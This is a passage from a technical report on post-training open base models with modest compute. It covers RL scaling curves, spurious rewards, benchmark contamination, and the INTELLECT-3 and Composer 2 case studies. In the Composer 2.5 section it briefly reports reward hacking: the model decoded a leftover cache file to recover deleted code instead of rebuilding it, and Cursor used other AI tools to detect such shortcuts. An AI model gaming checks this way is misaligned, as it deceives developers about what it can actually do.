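- If it knows the steps but almost never puts them together, reinforcement learning may fail for lack of any success to reward, and examples of complete solutions should help.
- If it lacks some of the steps, it needs further training on them first.

Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem took two to four steps and used both operations. Qu fine-tuned copies of each model on one or both operations, and added 100 or 300 examples of combined problems for some copies. Qu then ran the same GRPO procedure on all of them.

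The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO, in per cent.

| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| One operation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

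After training on examples of each operation but none that combined them, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, yet solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. GRPO then failed to improve either Qwen model, but adding 100 combined examples to the training data was enough for it to work.

Gemma was the exception because it already produced a few correct answers that GRPO could reward. The training logs show that, before GRPO, it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If Qu had looked only at the test problems, Gemma would have seemed as unpromising as the other two models. A team should therefore sample a base model on the problems it plans to train on rather than rely on benchmark scores.

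Full-solution support predicted the results well, but primitive coverage was a less reliable predictor. Models that had learned one operation and then seen 300 combined examples still failed almost every isolated test of the other operation, although they used it correctly inside some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage adds any predictive power. The tasks are also far simpler than real problems, which rarely break down into a single agreed list of steps.

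### Why a lower pretraining loss can mislead

Full-solution support has a theoretical counterpart. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that a base is ready for post-training if it gives good answers enough probability to turn up in sampling. They measure this with the coverage profile:

Cov(N) = the share of good answers for which (probability in the reference data) / (probability under the base) ≥ N

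N is roughly the number of attempts a developer can practically make. A good answer counts as out of reach if the base model makes it at least N times less likely than it should be, so a lower Cov(N) is better. Developers usually judge pretraining by its loss, which depends on the average logarithm of the ratio between how likely an answer should be and how likely the model makes it. Because it is an average, the loss can be low even when the model almost never gives some good answers.

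The table compares two hypothetical base models. Model A gives every good answer one-twentieth of the probability it should have. Model B gives 90% of good answers the right probability and the other 10% only one-millionth of the right probability. The loss column shows how far each model's loss on a whole answer is above the lowest possible loss.

| | Excess loss | Out of reach at N = 10 | Out of reach at N = 100 |
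|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 1.4 | 10% | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss and does better with few attempts. But a tenth of good answers are almost impossible to sample from it, while a developer who can make 100 attempts can get all of them from Model A.

Chen and colleagues prove that a low enough loss guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful here. For an excess loss of 3.0 and a 10% failure rate, their formula gives about e³⁰ attempts, or 10 trillion, while Model A would need about 45. The guarantee is even weaker for reasoning models, because the loss for a whole answer generally grows with its length.

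Their theory implies that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage faster than it improves loss, provided that the training text contains good answers. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, however, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one to build on.

The proof covers picking the best of N answers. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Nobody can calculate the coverage profile of a real base model, because the reference probabilities are unknown, so pass@k on problems like those in training is the practical substitute. Loss is still informative. Cursor, for example, has linked lower loss in the base model to higher reward in later reinforcement learning.

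### Qwen and Llama under the same training

Base models of similar size can respond very differently to the same recipe. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same 250 steps of PPO. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

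The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting an intermediate goal, and working backward from the target. Before any post-training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them than the smaller one but still rarely abandoned a failing approach, so increasing model size alone wasn't enough to produce that habit.

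To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. Reinforcement learning then improved Llama as much as it had improved Qwen. Llama did equally well after fine-tuning on solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers, so the improvement did not depend on correct answers. When the team replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama's score stayed at 30 to 35%, so extra length did not explain the improvement either.

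Continued pretraining also worked. The team selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen, while a control model trained on similar pages without the habits improved little. One pass through 8.3 million tokens takes a 3B model about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or six minutes on a single H100 at 40% utilization. Selecting and rewriting the pages required additional compute and a stronger model.

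The researchers chose Countdown partly because it needs little knowledge, so their result is weak evidence about base models that lack facts. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Llama models that were first mid-trained on structured reasoning text came close to Qwen under reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen has an advantage because Alibaba had already done something similar.

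### Gains from random rewards

Qwen can also improve when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and compared the resulting MATH-500 scores. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and assigning rewards at random by 21.4.

This happens because GRPO's clipping makes the updates uneven. Without clipping, random rewards should push each rollout up as often as down. Once a token's probability has moved outside the clipping limits around its value under the older model, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but still allows updates that would move it back. On average, random rewards therefore push the token back toward its old probability.

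Only one of those limits can matter for a token that was already very likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 85% and ε at 0.2. The upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2, or 102%, which no probability can reach, while the lower limit is 68%. The token is therefore sometimes pushed up and never down, and the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and the pushes balance out. DeepSeek's setting of ε = 10 for R1 would not have created this upward push, because it left no lower limit that a token's probability could reach.

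According to *Spurious Rewards*, clipping amplifies behaviour that pretraining has already made likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such behaviour is reasoning in computer code, which tends to accompany correct answers. On this account, random rewards make the model reason in code more often without teaching it any mathematics. Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with the same training.

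Researchers don't agree that this is the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that meaningless rewards also helped Llama on two tasks, although that model almost never reasons in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which suggests that some of them came from the test rather than the training.

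### Test problems in the pretraining data

MATH-500 comes from a set of problems that has been on the web since 2021, often with full solutions, so a model pretrained on a large web crawl may have read both. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. A model that has never seen a problem is very unlikely to complete it word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly.

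| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (school contest problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it answered 2% correctly. This drop is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen many of the older problems during training. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3.

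Contamination also affects the pass@k dispute, because a base model that has memorized AIME 2024 answers will appear able to solve more problems than it can. But it can't explain the whole dispute, because Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on Minerva, which Qwen2.5 shows almost no sign of having memorized.

Contamination is a less certain explanation for the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. But the new problems were long sums with decimal answers, which differ from contest problems in other ways besides being new, so the experiment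 doesn't isolate memory as the cause.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination by pointing out that none of its training datasets are among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weaker evidence than a direct test for memorization, because a list of sources can't show everything a web crawl picked up. Even if Qwen2.5-Math never saw the training problems, it may have seen the test problems.

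### How a cheap recipe comes to look good

Contamination inflates the gain from training most when the starting score also understates what the base model can do. Suppose a base model has memorized the answers to half the problems in an old test and can work out 20% of the others, so it could get 60% right. Before training, it scores only 40% because it puts its answer in the required format two-thirds of the time. A short training run of almost any kind teaches it the format and raises its score by 20 points. On new problems, where it has no memorized answers, the same training raises its score from 13% to 20%, a gain of only 7 points.

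Qwen's base models have low starting scores of this kind. They do much worse on MATH-500 when the tester wraps each question in Qwen's official chat format, which base models haven't been trained to use. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought it back to its score without that format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that the same model repeated itself at the end of about 20% of its answers, which can prevent it from giving a final result. Showing it one worked example, without any training, raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%, a larger gain than *Spurious Rewards* reports for random rewards.

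Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from official releases or standard evaluations. They too argue for measuring gains against a well-prompted base model.

A government comparing low-compute recipes should ask for results on tests published after the base model, and on base models from more than one family. The AIME 2025 results of R1 and OpenThinker3-7B meet the first condition. Claims that rest only on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 scores from a Qwen2.5 base deserve more doubt. The government should also ask for a control run with random rewards, which takes no more compute than the real run. If the control produces most of the same gain, the model has learned very little from the recipe.

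### What to look for in a base

Knowledge is the hardest thing to add through reinforcement learning. A model can't deduce a court ruling or a place name that wasn't in its training data, and even R1 remained weak on obscure facts. Continued pretraining can supply such facts. At V3's pretraining rate, a modest cluster could train a model of that size on 100 billion new tokens in about 18 hours, but many countries would struggle to find that much good text in their own language. The new text can also displace older knowledge, which is why Zhang and colleagues kept 20% of the older material in their mid-training data.

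Repairing a reasoning skill takes much less training if the base model already has the component skills. Gandhi and colleagues needed 8.3 million tokens, and Qu needed 100 to 300 examples, though both worked with small models and simple tasks. Finding out which skill is missing is harder. Qu suggests giving the base model the first few steps of a correct solution and seeing whether it can finish. If it can, it probably knows the remaining steps but has trouble choosing or connecting them.

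Context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once, limits how long it can reason. R1-Zero became more accurate when DeepSeek let it write longer responses, which a base limited to a few thousand tokens could not have produced. Continued pretraining on long documents can extend the context length. For V3, this extension would have taken the yardstick cluster five days, so a base that already handles long texts saves a sizeable part of a month's compute.

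Size is the one property on this list that continued pretraining doesn't change. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning helped only the larger models. The larger models were probably also better pretrained, and a well-prepared 7B model can now do better than the small models in those experiments. Still, a small model can store fewer facts, which hurt DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model on science questions. A larger base takes more compute for every rollout and user request, but a team that starts with a base too small for its purpose will have to replace it and repeat the post-training.

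## INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2: how much compute the strongest results took

DeepSeek post-trained R1 in 147,000 GPU-hours, or about six days on the yardstick cluster. That was in January 2025, and other developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

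Two companies have built on open base models with larger compute budgets than R1's and described their methods in detail. Prime Intellect used about as much compute for INTELLECT-3 as the yardstick cluster provides in a month. Cursor gives no GPU-hours for its Composer models, but it probably used more compute on the latest one than the cluster could provide in a year. How much a larger budget helps depends on how quickly the gains from reinforcement learning run out.

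### How scores grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, trained an 8B model by reinforcement learning on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each held-back problem 16 times, and the team recorded the average share of correct attempts. After the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

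R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three numbers describe the run:

- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- M is the midpoint, the amount of compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain.
- B is the steepness. A higher B means that the score rises more sharply around the midpoint and gets close to the ceiling sooner.

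Suppose a model starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 65% and reaches its midpoint at 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38% | 33% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 57% |
| 16,000 | 57% | 63% |
| 32,000 | 61% | 64% |

If B is 2, the first 4,000 GPU-hours after the midpoint add 12 points, while the last 16,000 add less than two. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute shrinks the remaining distance to the ceiling to about a quarter of its previous size if B is 2, and to about half if B is 1.

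A country with a small cluster may finish only a few points behind a rival that uses the same base model, problems and recipe but ten times the compute. If the rival has a better base model or recipe, though, its scores may level off higher, and the country can't close that gap with extra GPU-hours.

A team can fit the curve early in a run and use it to predict the rest. In the longest test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem when fitted to the same data. When the team repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points, so the team treats differences under two points as noise.

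These experiments themselves used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Each test of a single design choice used 3,500 to 4,000, and later comparisons used 16,000 each. They ran on Nvidia GB200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. If each GB200 did two and a half times the work of an H100, the study would occupy the yardstick cluster for about six weeks. A national team can read the results for free, but it would need to set aside compute for similar tests on any task the study didn't cover.

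### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one part at a time. One of the largest improvements came from higher numerical precision. Large training runs use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the model, and these programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO uses the ratio between these probabilities to measure how much the model has changed, so the discrepancy is counted as a change in the model. Calculating the model's final layer at 32-bit precision in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

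The clipping rule also made a large difference. GRPO's rule stops learning from a token whose probability has moved too far. An alternative called CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it, and it reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.

Other changes helped less, including dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Using larger batches and allowing about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 both slowed progress at first but raised the performance the run could eventually reach, so a team that chose its settings from a short trial would have rejected both.

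The team then combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by reversing one choice at a time. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8B model with the other improvements in place, though it still helped a larger model. So the gains from individual settings can't simply be added together, and several different combinations may work about equally well. A newcomer should copy a complete recipe tested at scale, because they can expect to lose more from an unstable run than from missing one refinement.

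The base model also mattered. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters. Scout passed the 8B model's final score with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. This suggests that a better base model can save a lot of post-training compute, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, because the two models differ in both.

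The fitted ceiling applies to one base model and one set of training problems. It describes accuracy on a single attempt at similar problems, so it doesn't show how well the model would do in another subject. A team can also start a new curve by adding harder problems, which both Prime Intellect and Cursor did in some form.

### INTELLECT-3: a month on the yardstick cluster

Among these cases, INTELLECT-3 is the closest match to what a modest national cluster could do. Prime Intellect trained it from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). Z.ai had also post-trained this base and released the result as GLM-4.5-Air, so the two finished models show what different teams achieved from the same pretraining.

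Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200s for two months, including test runs. That is at most 512 × 24 × 61, or about 750,000 GPU-hours. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so the project would take the yardstick cluster about a month. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $1.5 million, five times R1's bill, though R1's figure left out most of DeepSeek's experiments. The INTELLECT-3 report lists 22 authors. Many countries could assemble a team of that size, although finding 22 people with the right experience would be harder.

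Prime Intellect began with distillation, fine-tuning the base on about 6 million examples from public datasets. These were mostly reasoning in mathematics, programming and science, generated by R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. The examples total 217 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its own distilled models. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, one pass takes 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 11,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization. The real figure was probably higher, because the rule omits some of the computation for very long texts, but even three times as much would take the yardstick cluster less than a day and a half.

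A second, shorter round of fine-tuning covered software engineering and using tools such as web search. It also trained the model on texts of up to 98,000 tokens to prepare it for long tasks.

The team then ran reinforcement learning on several kinds of problem at once, including 21,200 mathematics problems, 29,300 science questions, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming tasks. In other tasks, the model had to search the web for an answer or fix a fault in a real software project, with up to 200 actions per attempt. Each training step used 256 problems, with 16 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens for each problem.

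Each INTELLECT-3 training step took about 25 minutes on 480 chips, or 200 GPU-hours. That comes to about ten cents per rollout, compared with four cents for R1-Zero, even though INTELLECT-3 has a third as many active parameters. Longer rollouts probably explain much of the difference. At this rate, 500 steps would use as many GPU-hours as the whole R1-Zero run.

### Keeping the chips busy

When rollouts vary greatly in length, most chips finish early and wait for the slowest. Prime Intellect avoided this delay with asynchronous training, in which 352 chips generated rollouts continuously while another 128 updated the model. As soon as a group of rollouts finished, the system started another.

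Whenever a new version of the model was ready, the chips generating rollouts paused, loaded it and continued the same rollouts. One answer could therefore contain text from several versions. The team discarded rollouts that spanned more than eight updates, because text from an old version is a poor basis for updating the current one. Each training step took more than twice as long when the chips didn't load new versions partway through rollouts. A national team with less efficient software could therefore need two months of reinforcement learning to match one month of Prime Intellect's.

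Senghaas and colleagues found that the mismatch between the writing and updating programs, which had lowered the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' early tests, could also make a run collapse after several days. To deal with this, they ignored any token whose probability under the updated model was less than half, or more than five times, the probability recorded when the token was written.

Checking the answers took further engineering. The automatic mathematics checker sometimes rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, so a separate 7B model reviewed every answer the checker marked wrong. For programming, the team ran more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once. Standard cluster software took up to 2.5 seconds to start each command at that scale, so Prime Intellect wrote its own. A count of GPU-hours doesn't include this work, but the company has published its training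 software and problem collections, which would save another team much of the effort.

### What an outside team added

Senghaas and colleagues tested INTELLECT-3 and Z.ai's models under the same settings. The table also includes GLM-4.6, a later Z.ai model with more than three times as many parameters as INTELLECT-3. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from many subjects, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions.

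| Test (%) | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | Difference | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | +6.2 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | +6.0 | 90.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | +7.8 | 73.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | +1.1 | 78.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | +1.3 | 13.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | +8.0 | 83.1 |

(GLM-4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam comes from Artificial Analysis.)

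INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base, on every test, by five points on average. So an outside team with a month of the yardstick cluster's compute could improve on the work of the company that built the base. The gain over the base before any post-training would be larger, but a government can download GLM-4.5-Air for free, so the five points are the more relevant measure of what the extra training adds.

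The true difference may be smaller, because Prime Intellect's set-up may understate the scores of other developers' models, including GLM-4.5-Air. In these tests, the updated R1 scored 73.4% on AIME 2025. It should have done better than the original R1, which DeepSeek had reported solved 11.3 of 15 problems, or 75%, on that year's contest.

The table also can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Scores rose during that stage and were still rising when the team stopped, which suggests that more compute would have helped. But INTELLECT-3 had already been trained on millions of R1's answers before that stage began. It finished three points behind R1-0528, its main teacher, on GPQA but beat it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, which distillation alone would not usually achieve.

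GLM-4.6 was already available when Senghaas and colleagues published these results, and it did better than INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests. A government that had waited for Z.ai's next release would have had a slightly stronger model without training anything. But GLM-4.6 needs much more memory to run, so INTELLECT-3 still had an advantage for a country with few chips.

The results don't establish that INTELLECT-3 was near-frontier. The comparison includes no closed models, and none of the six tests measures long tasks with tools, which the team had trained the model to do.

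### Composer 2: a coding specialist built on Kimi K2.5

For a long time Cursor's coding tools mainly gave access to other companies' models, but in March 2026 the company released Composer 2, which it trained from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the method. Kimi K2.5 is about ten times the size of INTELLECT-3, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

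Cursor compared three base models on coding knowledge, keeping track of changes to a file, and predicting Cursor's private code. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the last two, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which scored 83.2% on coding knowledge against DeepSeek's 68.9% and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored tests of the models as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much that the starting score is a poor guide. This agrees with the evidence from small models that a team should choose a base for its knowledge and component skills.

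The first stage was continued pretraining on a large body of text, most of it code. Cursor spent most of this stage's compute on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the passages to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

To check that this preparation was worthwhile, Cursor tested it on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same small dataset, and then ran identical reinforcement learning on all three. Copies with lower loss on Cursor's code reached higher reward.

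That supports preparing a base before reinforcement learning, but the test has only three points. Because it measured reward after a fixed number of steps, it also doesn't show whether the better-prepared copies had a higher ceiling on Khatri and colleagues' curve or only climbed faster. The result doesn't imply that a team should pick the base with the lowest loss, either. Among the bases Cursor considered, DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest loss, but Cursor chose a different one.

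### Reinforcement learning in real coding environments

In the second stage, Cursor trained Composer on tasks that resembled its users' requests. Each attempt ran in a virtual computer containing a software project, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The model had the same tools and instructions as in the finished product. Cursor's system could start more than 500 of these virtual computers a second in each cluster, and the training run used GPUs in three regions.

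Cursor trained asynchronously, as Prime Intellect did, but never used the same problem twice. Coding tasks can be too long for the model's context window, so Composer learned to summarize its progress and continue from the summaries. The reward for a finished task also applied to the summaries, which taught the model to keep the information it would need later.

Cursor also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation from the advantage calculation. That division can turn a trivial difference in reward into a strong signal. Suppose all eight rollouts solve a task, but one loses 0.01 points for poor style. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, while a completely wrong answer received only −0.58 in the earlier example with two correct rollouts out of eight. Cursor only subtracts the mean, so the rollout with poor style gets an advantage of about −0.009.

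Composer's training includes many such small penalties. Cursor rewards clear communication and good coding style as well as working code, and it penalizes wasted effort. The penalty for wasted effort rises steeply at first and then flattens, so ten extra actions add more to the penalty on a simple request than on a task that needs hundreds. The team had to watch for side effects and add new rewards during the run. One side effect was that the model started writing long passages of reasoning in its code comments.

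### Composer 2's scores

CursorBench is Cursor's own test, made up of tasks from its engineers' work. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work. Where the table gives two figures, the first comes from Cursor's tests and the second from the model's developer, except that the first figure for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench comes from the public leaderboard.

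| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 came close to the best closed models of early 2026 at coding and scored well above its base model, Kimi K2.5, though the gain varied by test. It gained 25 points on CursorBench and 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored nearly nine points above Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 but less than one point above Moonshot's.

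Cursor has good reasons for using its own test. Public benchmarks often leak into training data, and they specify tasks in more detail than real users do. A typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and describes the problem in 390 characters. The code is also private, so other models are unlikely to have been trained on it. But Cursor trained Composer with the same tools and on similar kinds of request, and its competitors were not trained this way. CursorBench is therefore a fair measure of how well Composer serves Cursor's customers, but a weaker measure of how well it codes elsewhere. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* includes no tests outside software, so it can't show that the model is near-frontier in the broad sense.

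Cursor also provides evidence on the disputed question of whether reinforcement learning extends what a base model can do. Composer's average score rose during training, and so did its best-of-K score, the equivalent of pass@k. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model learned to reach more correct solutions. The result matters because earlier evidence came from models of 32B parameters or smaller. Composer never trained on the same problem twice, which may have helped, since the small models that ended up solving a narrower range of problems had trained on the same ones many times.

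However, as in the earlier pass@k experiments, such a rise is strong evidence only when K is large. Cursor's result makes it less likely that reinforcement learning narrows the range of tasks a large model can solve, but it doesn't identify any task that Kimi K2.5 could never have solved.

### Composer 2.5 and the supply of hard tasks

Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the main changes were harder tasks and a new form of feedback. As Composer improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor created harder ones throughout the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

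In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests show whether Composer succeeded. Composer found ways around some of these tasks. In one case, it decoded a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor used other AI tools to detect such shortcuts.

The new feedback method addresses a weakness of rewarding a whole rollout at once. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist but finishes the task after hundreds of other actions, that one mistake hardly affects the reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to give the changed probabilities without the hint. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model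 with the hint.

Independent tests confirm that Composer 2.5 is a strong coding model. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's coding-agent index with a score of 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65). In its faster, more expensive mode, it cost an average of $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had replaced those two models at the top of broader indexes.

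### Estimating Cursor's compute

Cursor hasn't said how many GPU-hours went into either model. The best available clue is a chart dividing Composer 2.5's total training compute between Cursor and Moonshot. AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gives the split as 85% for Cursor's own training, 7.5% for Kimi K2 and 7.5% for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot developed from K2. This is a secondary source, so the percentages are less certain than the figures in Cursor's own text.

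They can still support a rough estimate. If Moonshot pretrained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on about 15.5 trillion tokens, pretraining took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K2 accounts for 7.5% of total compute, the total is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Cursor's share is 3.4 × 10²⁵.

A more cautious estimate relies only on the 85% figure. It treats K2's pretraining as all of Moonshot's 15%, leaving out the compute Moonshot added for K2.5. The total is then 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cursor's share is 1.7 × 10²⁵.

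| Estimate | Cursor's share (FLOP) | H100-hours at 40% utilization | Time on the yardstick cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 12 million | 16 months |
| Using the full split | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 24 million | 33 months |

Either figure would put Cursor's additional training in the same range as the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for all of GPT-4's training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the chip time would cost about $24 million or $47 million. The cautious figure is also about 16 times the most compute Prime Intellect could have used for INTELLECT-3.

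Several assumptions could change these results:

- The chart may measure cost or chip time instead of FLOP. Cursor used newer chips than Moonshot probably did for K2, so the shares would then convert differently.
- Cursor's 85% may include experiments, or the training of Composer 2, as well as the final run.
- The yardstick assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. Cursor did much of its training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which run faster on suitable chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic on H100s could cut the time by up to half.
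- At 10% utilization, which is possible in reinforcement learning, the yardstick cluster would need more than five years even for the cautious estimate.

Cursor's plans for its next model offer a rough check on the compute estimate for Composer 2.5. Cursor and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new run would take 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. That is a plausible size for a frontier run, so at least the order of magnitude of the Composer 2.5 estimate is believable.

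If the 85% figure is right, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base. R1's post-training took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3. The premise that post-training takes a small share of pretraining compute held for R1 in January 2025 but fails for Composer 2.5. Similar results might take less compute than Cursor used, since some of it may have contributed little. But a government that wants to match the leading coding models by this method should not plan on needing as little compute as R1 did.

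Cursor's decision to train its next model from scratch is also relevant to the argument for open bases. The company made this choice even though it had a strong base, a specialized product, plenty of realistic tasks and far more compute than a modest national cluster. A deal reached in April made the training possible by giving Cursor access to SpaceX's hardware. It also gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, a right it has since exercised. Cursor says the new model will benefit from the million H100-equivalents in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The yardstick cluster would need between 16 and 32 years for a run of the size Cursor's plans imply.

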